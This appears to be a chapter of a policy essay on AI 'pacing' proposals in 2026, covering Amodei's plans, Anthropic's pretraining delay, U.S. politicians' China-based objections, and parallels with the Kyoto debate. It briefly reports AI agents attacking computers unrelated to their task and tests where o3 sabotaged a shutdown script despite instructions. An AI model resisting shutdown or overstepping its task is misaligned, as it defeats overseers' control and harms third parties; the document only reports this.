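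### Amodei's plan

One of them was Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI was now speeding up the development of more AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was what he called the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6–12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

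Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used the time well. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order.

| Step | Who has to take part | What they would do |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company | Give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees |
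| Democratic coordination | Frontier companies in democratic countries, with government support | Agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Coordinate as far as possible, with ways to verify compliance |

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators immediately, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of its rivals. The evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

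This was a sensible place to start, because each company needs to know whether the others are really slowing down. Amodei was at least preparing for his offer to be accepted, unlike the Cold War officials who proposed troop limits without studying them.

Anthropic did not, however, undertake to observe the limits on progress alone, and Amodei noted that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without the government's help. Competition law usually prevents competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. He also said that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI", an arrangement that would suit whichever company was ahead.

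Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was in the lead. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters, was beating OpenAI and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf granted that Amodei's concern was genuine, but doubted that the industry should police itself. A slowdown that preserves everyone's position favors the leader over the companies trying to catch up, and the leader also has the most to lose by slowing down alone. Anthropic therefore had a reason to want a coordinated slowdown whether or not it was worried about safety.

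According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to the plan. Their support was encouraging because a coordinated slowdown was impossible without them, but they gave up very little by agreeing with a plan that requires everyone else to act.

### The delay of November 2026

Anthropic took more voluntary steps that autumn, which Amodei listed on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), alongside principles for a federal law. The company had postponed pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. No particular incident had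 prompted the delay.

Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on making models more capable to projects such as alignment. It would also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wanted the law to impose a longer wait on all frontier companies, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

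Like the European Union's climate offer, this combines a modest step that Anthropic would take alone with a larger one that it wanted everyone to take. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what each step would achieve, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the median results.

| Measure | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
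|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, the one Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, the one Amodei wants in law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

Both estimates assume that the wait stays in place the whole time AI progress is speeding up, though Anthropic has called its version an experiment. The estimate for the longer wait also generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

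The six-week delay was far less effective, postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days in the same group's model, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its research. Its staff can keep looking for better methods while the pretraining run waits, and use them when it starts. The 14-day wait does more because it applies again each time the company trains a better model.

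Gould and Bostock (2026) also used the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, so their work is not independent confirmation. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. Even the longer wait gains little time because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. The 126-day delay is about a third of a year, while Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.

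Amodei nevertheless called six weeks "very substantial", in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. He explained that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers from one another, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds a year. If Anthropic's closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay to the next model could use up nearly half of that lead.

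He and Lifland may both be right, because they are measuring different things. A delay can hurt the company that makes it and still give everyone else almost no extra time. That supports Amodei's view that companies need to slow down together. But Anthropic chose a kind of delay that left most of its research running, so the estimate does not rule out that a lone company could gain more time with a different kind.

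Some readers doubted that the delay had slowed Anthropic down. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead. Embedded evaluators could settle such questions if a company lets them see its training schedule and publish what they find.

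Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, harshly criticized the 14-day wait. He had earlier compared the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September plan to slowing down to 50 km/h. After reading Amodei's follow-up, he decided he should have said 85 km/h instead of 50, and he thinks the driver needs to stop.

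### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Amodei still considers pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology and he thinks companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely. That promise does not depend on rivals, but outsiders can't check whether Anthropic still believes this, and the people who hold that belief have a great deal of money and pride invested in being right.

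He argues for staying in the race partly because of what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. A company that stopped would gradually lose this influence. Its customers and researchers might also move to less careful rivals, which would be a form of leakage.

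Roger Dearnaley, in another comment on StanislavKrym's post, put rough numbers on this argument. In his example, AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if the careful company builds it first, and 60% if a rival does. If the careful company has an even chance of being first, staying in the race gives a 70% chance of a good outcome and leaving gives 60%, so leaving would be a mistake.

But that calculation assumes that the careful company's presence does not speed up the race. Suppose competing with it makes everyone hurry, which lowers both chances by 5 percentage points. Staying then gives 65%, which is still better than the 60% from leaving. If the loss is 15 points, staying gives 55% and the company should leave. With these figures, it should stay only if speeding up the race lowers the chances by less than 10 points.

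Amodei acknowledges this downside, accepting that the Race to the Top works best for a leading company and that being ahead also "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the downside is too great. He argues that Anthropic is drawing others into a race towards superintelligence and another towards safety standards he considers woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company can still influence others from second place.

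The problem gets worse if several companies reason the same way. Suppose two companies each believe they are the careful one, and each does Dearnaley's calculation and decides to stay in the race. Both might prefer to slow down together if that raised the chance of a good outcome to 85%, but neither will move first, and each can cite the other as its reason for continuing. Their conditions would block a slowdown even if both are sincere.

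Lifland wants the United States to act first by pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious. He wants the work to resume only if negotiations fail, and then as slowly as possible. He and his colleagues had argued in August that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn from the outputs of American models and might steal the models themselves. If so, a pause would shrink the leader's lead by less than the leader fears. But close rivals with strong research teams of their own would slow down much less.

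### The charge that Anthropic is not safe

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers say Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, yet "races to build it first". They also accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public, even though it has quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that suit it. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presents the statement as a challenge to the company's "safety" branding.

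The signers acknowledged that Anthropic's rivals were racing too, but complained that only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company while doing so. They did not argue that each company's condition excuses the others. Still, if Anthropic defends its speed by pointing to rivals, and its warnings help it raise money and hire people, the warnings may speed up the race.

Anthropic benefits from looking careful. Amodei says many recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and the share sale raised more than $81 billion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. In the earlier numerical example, goodwill like this makes a conditional offer attractive to an actor that hopes for a refusal. But a sincere actor gains the same goodwill, so the share sale is not evidence that Anthropic was insincere.

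Over 1,000 people signed within a week, including Joep Meindertsma, who founded the campaign group PauseAI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Like the 95 senators in 1997, they agreed on a text without agreeing on what should happen next. Signatories who all said that Anthropic was not safe could not have agreed on whether it should slow down.

### What the companies have done to get others to join

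A company that sincerely wants its rivals to slow down should try to make slowing down easier for them. Anthropic has done the most work on verification. In October 2026 it gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, employee-like access, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports.

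OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes its agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, under which OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. So within about two months of Amodei's first essay, a rival had matched the step that Anthropic took unconditionally. Amodei's example may have helped, but it is hard to say how much because the White House had also called for similar steps. Nobody was known to have matched the training delay by 5 December, though only five days had passed.

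Anthropic's record on legislation is more mixed. It prefers to slow everyone down through a federal law, which would deal with the competition-law problem and bind rivals that would not slow down voluntarily. But this makes its condition for slowing down depend on Congress. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in The Lord of the Rings who needs a day to say hello. Unless Congress acts much faster than that comparison suggests, Anthropic could keep supporting a law for years while it develops more powerful models.

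The content of the law matters too. In October a draft bill by Anthropic leaked, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged it not clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state regulation. The Center for AI Safety also says that Anthropic lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. By the end of November Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further, and that companies should remain liable for harm even if they complied with it. He had campaigned in 2025 against a proposal to block state laws without replacing them with federal ones.

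His November proposals are also much more specific than "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Altman, Musk and Hassabis can each say whether they would accept a 60-day wait if the others did, and evaluators inside their companies could check whether each company waited.

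## China in the American debate on limiting AI

When the heads of several AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson replied that, because of China, the United States could not slow down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and President Trump also wanted to stay ahead of China, and so did some of the industry's critics. If China accepted limits, some Americans who cite China would accept them too and others would carry on regardless, but the people with the most power over the decision have mostly not said what they would do.

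### Leaders who have not said what China could do

"We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," Johnson told CNN on 13 September, according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026), a republished Fox News report. He repeated the point to journalists two days later. Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026) adds that he expected Trump and Xi Jinping to "make commitments to one another" at their coming summit but rejected an international agency to regulate AI. He did not say which commitments he meant, or whether he would accept a moratorium if China adopted one too.

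Johnson also said AI companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to. This fits badly with his worry about China, because a voluntary slowdown would reduce the American lead as much as a compulsory one of the same length. Companies could at least speed up again quickly if China pulled ahead, whereas Congress might take months to repeal a law. But he seems to have objected partly to Congress giving the orders, which he would oppose whatever China did. Phifer (2026), in *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*, quotes him as wanting to "resist Congress jumping in". He did like the idea of independent auditors and more openness from developers, and the United States could require both without waiting for China.

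Bessent's position is less clear. He said AI labs should be accountable for what they create but that it was important to stay ahead of China, according to a Reuters story that Qi (2026) summarises in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, written for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. He could accept an agreement that slowed both countries equally, since the United States would stay ahead, but not one that let China catch up.

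Trump sounded less open to a deal at the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that he again opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If he is right, an agreement that stopped both countries from building superintelligence would keep the leading country from winning, so Chinese acceptance would give him no reason to stop. Yet two months later he was talking about "joint guardrails" with Xi, so the speech may be a poor guide to what he would sign.

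Republicans who distrust the industry use similar language. Amy Kremer, who chairs the group Humans First and has criticised the rapid spread of AI data centers, wants guardrails that protect children, workers and national security while "making sure China doesn't win the AI race". *S.Res. 490* (2025), a proposed Senate resolution introduced in November and referred to the Committee on Foreign Relations, goes further. Its title calls for the United States to achieve and maintain "artificial intelligence dominance". China could have met the Byrd–Hagel condition by accepting limits, but it could help the United States achieve dominance only by staying behind in AI.

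### Opponents of any binding agreement

Some analysts would refuse a binding agreement even if China offered one. *AI Dialogue with China*, written by the free-market think tank R Street a week before an earlier Trump–Xi summit, advises American officials to talk but not sign anything. It favours voluntary norms, discussion of military AI and crisis channels like the Cold War hotline, because none of these would constrain American developers.

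R Street gives two historical warnings. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the tonnage of battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, after the other signatories had organised their navies around the treaty's rules. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street argues that either could happen with AI, because a research programme that complies with a treaty looks the same from outside as one that breaks it, and nothing about a model is as easy to count as tonnage.

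These failures do not rule out every agreement. By R Street's own account, the naval treaty appeared to work for about a decade. The biological weapons treaty had no inspection system, so its failure supports requiring inspections more than it supports avoiding treaties. The INF Treaty had inspectors and eliminated thousands of missiles, although missiles are much easier to count than AI experiments.

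R Street also doesn't want the talks to involve "verifiable metrics" under any circumstances. It worried that finance officials would negotiate them, since Bessent was to lead the American side, and it may have objected only to badly designed metrics. But someone whose main complaint is that nobody can detect cheating would normally want engineers to look for a way to detect it.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose limits even more strongly in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They think China favours arms control because it is behind and would gain by slowing everyone else down while it sped up. They also argue that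 inspectors would have nothing to count, because the same model can write a legal brief or a phishing campaign. They put the chance that any treaty would really limit the most advanced work in autocratic countries at "essentially zero", and recommend developing AI as fast as possible.

They would also deny China advanced chips and the tools to make them, which American and allied companies largely control. They acknowledge that buyers evade the current controls. In one case, Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly disguising the destination of servers that contained restricted Nvidia chips.

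This plan is in tension with their view that verification is nearly impossible. If governments could track chips well enough to keep them out of China, they could also estimate how many China had, which would be a first step toward checking compliance with a limit. Blocking a sale is easier than finding out what someone does with chips already installed in a Chinese data center, but both depend on knowing where the chips are.

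Dodge and Hochberg acknowledge the danger from AI itself. They describe tests in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a script meant to shut it down in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when testers had told it to allow the shutdown. They take this as a reason to stop the technology from spreading to adversaries. But if developers might lose control of their own models, developing AI as fast as possible at home increases that risk, even if China gets no more chips.

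### Americans who want China to join

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called in September for an agreement with China "on basic inspections and safety standards". Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, wanted Trump and Xi to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" deal to end the competition. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to start by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research. These advocates want Washington to ask China for an agreement, and they have said, at least in outline, what they would do if China agreed.

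Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants China in the final stage of his plan. He told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. Some stages of his plan don't depend on them, but he also urged tighter controls on chip exports to China, which gives Chinese officials a reason to suspect that he wants their companies to slow down more than his own.

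### A bill that would not wait for China

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would limit American AI whatever China did. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists a permanent ban on superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI development. The pause would end once a new federal agency was running and had set safety rules. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

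None of the duties in the summary depends on foreign action. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* likewise describes an American ban and pause, along with an instruction to seek agreements to prevent superintelligence worldwide. The government would also coordinate with allies and use export controls. The American limits would apply even if every other country refused to make an agreement.

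The European Union committed unconditionally to a modest emissions cut and offered a larger one if others acted. Sanders and Casar would make the whole of their strict American limit unconditional. The libertarian magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that their bill also forbids anyone to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits. One is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it, and the sponsors have said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". By that description, the bill would outlaw models that American companies already have, while China could keep and improve its equivalents unless export controls or an agreement stopped it.

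This worried even some people who wanted regulation. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had called in 2023 for a federal AI agency and was open to a temporary pause, perhaps of several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed a "permanent, unilateral ban". He objected less to Sanders's social media post, which called for a "global" pause, although an American law could not impose one.

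Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. He replied that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". That is a good answer to Johnson's suggestion that companies regulate themselves, but it does not address people who would support a law as long as China had one too.

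*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. In November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he hoped might attract Republicans.

Sanders had already tried a different approach to other countries in March. The U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026) would stop construction until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI. According to an unofficial summary, congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), it would also restrict exports of important AI hardware to countries without comparable laws. The United States would act first and then press other countries to follow, much as the European Union does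 with its carbon charge on imports. Opposition to data centers extends well beyond the left. Sanders and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon share it, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

### How China responded

Chinese commentators saw little difference between Amodei's plan and Johnson's refusal. The experts Qi interviewed thought both men wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecom industry analyst, said that a leader struggling to keep its lead would like everyone else to slow down. He also predicted that no company would actually slow down. Two months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, but the delay was small and only slightly contradicted his prediction.

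The charge has some basis, although a state newspaper was unlikely to quote experts who welcomed the American plan. Amodei had presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead, and that lead was shrinking. Qi cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Companies could also download strong Chinese models for free.

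Dodge and Hochberg make the opposite accusation, that China wants limits because it is behind. Both accusations can be correct, depending on the kind of limit. Suppose American models score 95 on some scale of ability, Chinese models score 90, and both improve by 10 points a year. China is then half a year behind. If both countries agree to halve their speed, the gap is still 5 points, but China needs a year to cover it, so the American lead doubles in time. If both agree to stop at 100, American models get there in six months and Chinese models catch up six months later, which ends the American lead.

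An American who insists on staying ahead can accept a limit on how fast AI advances but not a cap on how capable it becomes, and a Chinese official who refuses to stay behind will want the reverse. If both governments hold to these positions, no agreement is acceptable to both, even if both sincerely want AI development to slow down.

China's own proposals focus on cooperation rather than limits on AI. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Dodge and Hochberg describe the contents as international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, and regard the organization as a way for Beijing to write the rules. Whether or not they are right about the motive, sharing technology would help other countries catch up. Their description includes no limit on China's most powerful models,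 which an American seeking reciprocal limits would want.

Asked about the "slow down" calls in September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticised fear-mongering and confrontation and called for open, inclusive development. He neither accepted nor ruled out a limit.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that the United States announced regular talks with China on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents as outcomes of the September summit in Washington. R Street had recommended roughly this. The channel could be valuable if a swarm of AI agents escaped from a laboratory in one country and attacked computers in the other, because officials could explain that it was an accident.

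The two presidents went a little further in Shenzhen in November, but how much further is unclear. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, writes that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), the written statements released after the talks contained no such agreement.

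So neither government announced inspections or a limit on how powerful its models could become, how quickly developers could improve them or how much computing power they could use. A promise to keep AI under human control requires only what every developer already claims to do. The talks show that China will discuss the dangers of AI with the United States, so a Chinese refusal is not certain. They do not show whether Johnson, Bessent or Trump would accept a limit if China proposed one, because China is not known to have done so.

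### How sure would each side need to be?

The serious case for reciprocity rests on what a country could lose by slowing down alone. Shlomit Wagman, a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that if American developers slow down while China continues at full speed, Washington could lose its advantage in what may be the century's most important technology. Because Beijing faces the same problem in reverse, Wagman (2026) concludes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too.

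How confident a side must be that the other will keep its word depends on how bad it is to fall behind and how bad it is to keep racing. In the first section's example, a willing side got 4 if both acted, 2 if neither did and 0 if it acted alone, so it needed to think the other side was more likely than not to keep its word. The table keeps 4 for a joint slowdown and changes the other two values, which are again invented.

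| View of the race | Both keep racing | It slows down alone | Confidence it needs in the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling behind is costly | 2 | 0 | More than 50% |
| Falling behind is a disaster | 2 | −6 | More than 80% |
| Falling behind is a disaster, and racing is dangerous too | −2 | −6 | More than 40% |
| Racing is worse than falling behind | −8 | −6 | None |

A country needs more confidence that the other side will comply if the two are military rivals, and less if it believes the race is dangerous in itself. Sanders, who calls AI "an existential threat to humanity", is close to the bottom row and has no reason to wait for China. Dodge and Hochberg would refuse a deal on any row but the last, because they think China is almost certain to cheat. Better inspections could persuade people between these positions, who might accept a deal at 80% confidence but currently have only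 50%.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, published by the research group Forethought, argues that the United States is less likely to fall behind China than people in Washington fear. He estimates that it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, which allows it to run more AI researchers and experiments at once and provide more AI workers for the economy and the armed forces. He therefore thinks the American advantage is much larger than the gap of a few months between the two countries' best models suggests, and that a slowdown would not eliminate it.

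Parrack considers several objections, including that China might pool its computing power while the United States could not. If four American companies shared the nine units equally, each would have 2.25 to a single Chinese project's one, a much smaller lead than nine to one. The argument also depends on export controls continuing to work, so it is less reassuring to anyone who, like Dodge and Hochberg, thinks they leak badly.

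### Terms that China might accept

Wagman wants the US and Chinese governments to agree in advance on warning signs rather than negotiate a general speed limit. These signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, models getting better at manipulating tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of computing power. If they showed that a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would have to slow or pause specified work before reaching it. The two governments would only need to agree that neither wants AI that escapes control or helps someone make a biological weapon, even if they disagree about censorship or surveillance.

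She accepts that perfect verification is impossible and wants cheating to be detectable and penalized heavily enough that the cheat expects no net gain. Larger penalties can partly make up for weaker detection, and vice versa. In the first section's example, an unwilling side gained 2 by breaking its promise. If inspectors always catch a cheat, a penalty just above 2 is enough to deter it. If they catch half of all cheats, the penalty has to exceed 4, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 20. This assumes that a cheat who is caught still keeps the gain, as it might after training a powerful model. Few penalties that China and the United States could impose on each other are likely to be that large, so the inspections would have to be fairly good.

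Her scheme also puts whichever country is ahead at a disadvantage. The leader would normally see the warning signs and brake first, while its rival kept going until it reached the same point. American officials who want to keep a lead might therefore dislike the scheme, though China would find it easier to accept than a permanent speed limit.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and his co-author Simon Goldstein argue that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They say the United States should therefore be ready to pressure China with "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. NATO's missiles similarly gave Moscow a reason to accept the zero option.

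A threat can produce a deal only if the side making it will drop it once the other side agrees. Access to advanced chips, for example, could be valuable in bargaining. But Dodge and Hochberg want to deny China chips regardless of any agreement. If China believes the restrictions will stay whatever it does, they give it no reason to accept limits. Chinese officials have to guess whether the Americans intend the restrictions to encourage a deal or to replace one.

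They would also have to know what they were agreeing to. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one has settled what "pacing" means or how a government would enforce it. He thinks governments will probably try it anyway as models improve, and may adopt a bad version if nobody has prepared a better one. Until someone prepares one, supporters in Washington can promise to slow down if China does, without specifying by how much, and opponents can say China would refuse, even though nobody has made it an offer.

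### The debate compared with 1997

China's role in this debate resembles its role in the argument over Kyoto. Many people with different aims agree that the United States should not fall behind China, just as 95 senators agreed that it should not act without developing countries. Johnson dislikes federal orders, Trump dislikes international control, Kremer wants to protect workers and Amodei wants time for safety research. All four can mention China without settling what China would have to do, much as Kerry, Byrd and Lott voted for the same clause but interpreted it in three different ways.

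Chinese experts now object to AI limits that might stop their companies from catching up with American ones. Developing countries made a similar objection in the 1990s, when they refused emission limits that might keep them poorer than the countries that had grown rich by burning coal and oil.

But the two situations differ in ways that affect how reasonable it is to wait.

| | Climate, 1997 | AI, 2026 |
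|---|---|---|
| Whose agreement the United States wanted | Developing countries, of which the Senate counted 129 | Mainly China |
| Earlier promise to exempt them | The Berlin Mandate | None |
| What acting alone might cost | Industry and jobs | Those, and perhaps a military advantage |
| Effect of a lone American limit on China | Could raise its emissions, through leakage | Could slow its AI too, by giving it less to copy |
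| Large companies | Many opposed any binding limit | Some asked for joint limits |

An American condition about China is easier to meet now than the Senate's condition was in 1997, in two respects. Bringing together the few countries with leading AI developers should be easier than winning commitments from most of the world. Governments also never promised that an AI agreement would exempt China, so American negotiators would not have to reopen a mandate.

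The security rivalry with China makes limits on AI harder to agree on than limits on emissions. A country that cut its emissions alone could lose steel orders, but some officials think that limiting AI alone could give China a decisive military advantage. Cheating would also be easier to hide, because a secret training run can look like any other work in a data center, whereas satellites can detect a power station's smoke.

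If the United States limited its emissions alone, leakage could raise China's, whereas Lifland and colleagues expect American limits on AI to slow Chinese developers too. If an American slowdown of ten months also slowed China by four, the United States would lose six months of its lead instead of ten. But talented researchers might move abroad during the slowdown, and China depends less on American models as its own improve.

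Public opinion gives Johnson's position less support than one might expect, though the evidence is indirect. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow. The question did not mention China, so some of the 64% may want a slowdown only if China joins. In the climate surveys that Tingley and Tomz collected, most Americans wanted to cut emissions whatever other countries did, but people may worry less about losing a few factories to China than about losing an arms race. A better poll would ask the same people whether they would support a limit if China accepted it, and again if China refused.

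In 1997 senators wrote down a condition and voted on it, though they disagreed about what it meant. American leaders have not done that for AI. A Chinese official could not tell from Johnson's "edge", Bessent's wish to stay ahead and Trump's unexplained guardrails whether any Chinese limit would be enough to satisfy them.

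## How to tell a condition that can be met from one that blocks

Outsiders can rarely prove why a politician or company set a reciprocity condition. They can, however, read its wording and watch what its authors do while they wait for an answer. That is often enough to judge whether the condition is likely to block a commitment. Six questions help:

1. Can the other party meet the condition in the talks now under way?
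2. Does the wording define an act that outsiders can measure?
3. Who decides whether the other party has met the condition?
4. What do its authors do in the meantime?
5. Do they work to make acceptance likelier?
6. Do they change the demand once the other party has met it?

Anyone can check a condition's wording on the day a government announces it. It may take months to see whether the government helps or hinders others in accepting the condition, and no one can see whether it will then ask for more until they accept.

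### The questions applied

| Condition | Possible in current talks? | Measurable? | Who decides? | In the meantime | Work towards acceptance | Did the demand change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate resolution, 1997 | No, the Berlin Mandate ruled it out | Partly | Each senator | No floor | Hagel tried to stop the diplomacy | Not tested |
| EU's 30% cut | Yes | Only for groups of countries | EU governments | 20% cut | Mainly by example | Not tested |
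| Australia's cuts above 5% | Yes | Mostly | The government, with an independent adviser | 5% cut | Little sign of any | Yes, a new government added requirements |
| Zero option, 1981 | Yes | Yes | Both governments | Prepared to deploy missiles | Made refusal costly | No |
| China in nuclear limits, 2019–20 | China refused to attend | No | The US government | Put off extending New START | No definite offer to China | Not tested; dropped |
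| Amodei's joint slowdown, 2026 | Partly, but competition law is an obstacle | Partly | Nobody yet | Short delays at Anthropic | Let evaluators in | Not tested |
| Johnson on an AI moratorium, 2026 | Unclear | No | Nobody | No moratorium | No sign of any | Not tested |

The zero option does best on these questions, although many officials expected the Soviet Union to refuse it and some hoped it would. Byrd seems to have meant his condition seriously, yet the Senate resolution does badly. The answers are therefore a better guide to whether a condition can produce an agreement than to whether the people who set it want one. Even a government that hopes for a refusal runs a real risk of acceptance when it asks for something specific that the other side can do.

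A firm floor does not make a condition any easier to meet. The EU had one, but its test for going further was still vague. Johnson's row is nearly empty because he never set a condition that China could meet.

### What clear terms are worth

Vague terms are a problem even when governments want to cooperate. In *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, Tørstad and Wiborg find that ambiguity leads governments to make cautious pledges under the Paris Agreement. They suggest that some countries with ambiguous targets would promise more if the terms were clearer.

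A negotiation experiment gives stronger evidence for simplicity. In *Focusing Climate Negotiations on a Uniform Common Commitment Can Promote Cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021), groups of four people negotiated payments into a common project. Everyone was better off if all four paid, but each person did best by paying nothing. Costs and benefits differed between people, as they do between countries.

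Some groups negotiated as governments did in Paris, with each person promising their own amount. Others tried to agree unanimously on a separate amount for each person, which is closer to the Kyoto approach. In a third version, each person proposed a single minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal bound everyone who had joined the talks.

When promises were enforceable, groups with a single minimum paid in 83% of the ideal amount, compared with 45% for groups that made individual promises and 48% for groups that negotiated separate amounts. Groups that agreed on separate amounts were nearly as ambitious as those with a single minimum, but only 43% of negotiations over separate amounts ended in agreement. With a single minimum, people could safely propose a high figure because nobody had to pay more than the least generous proposal.

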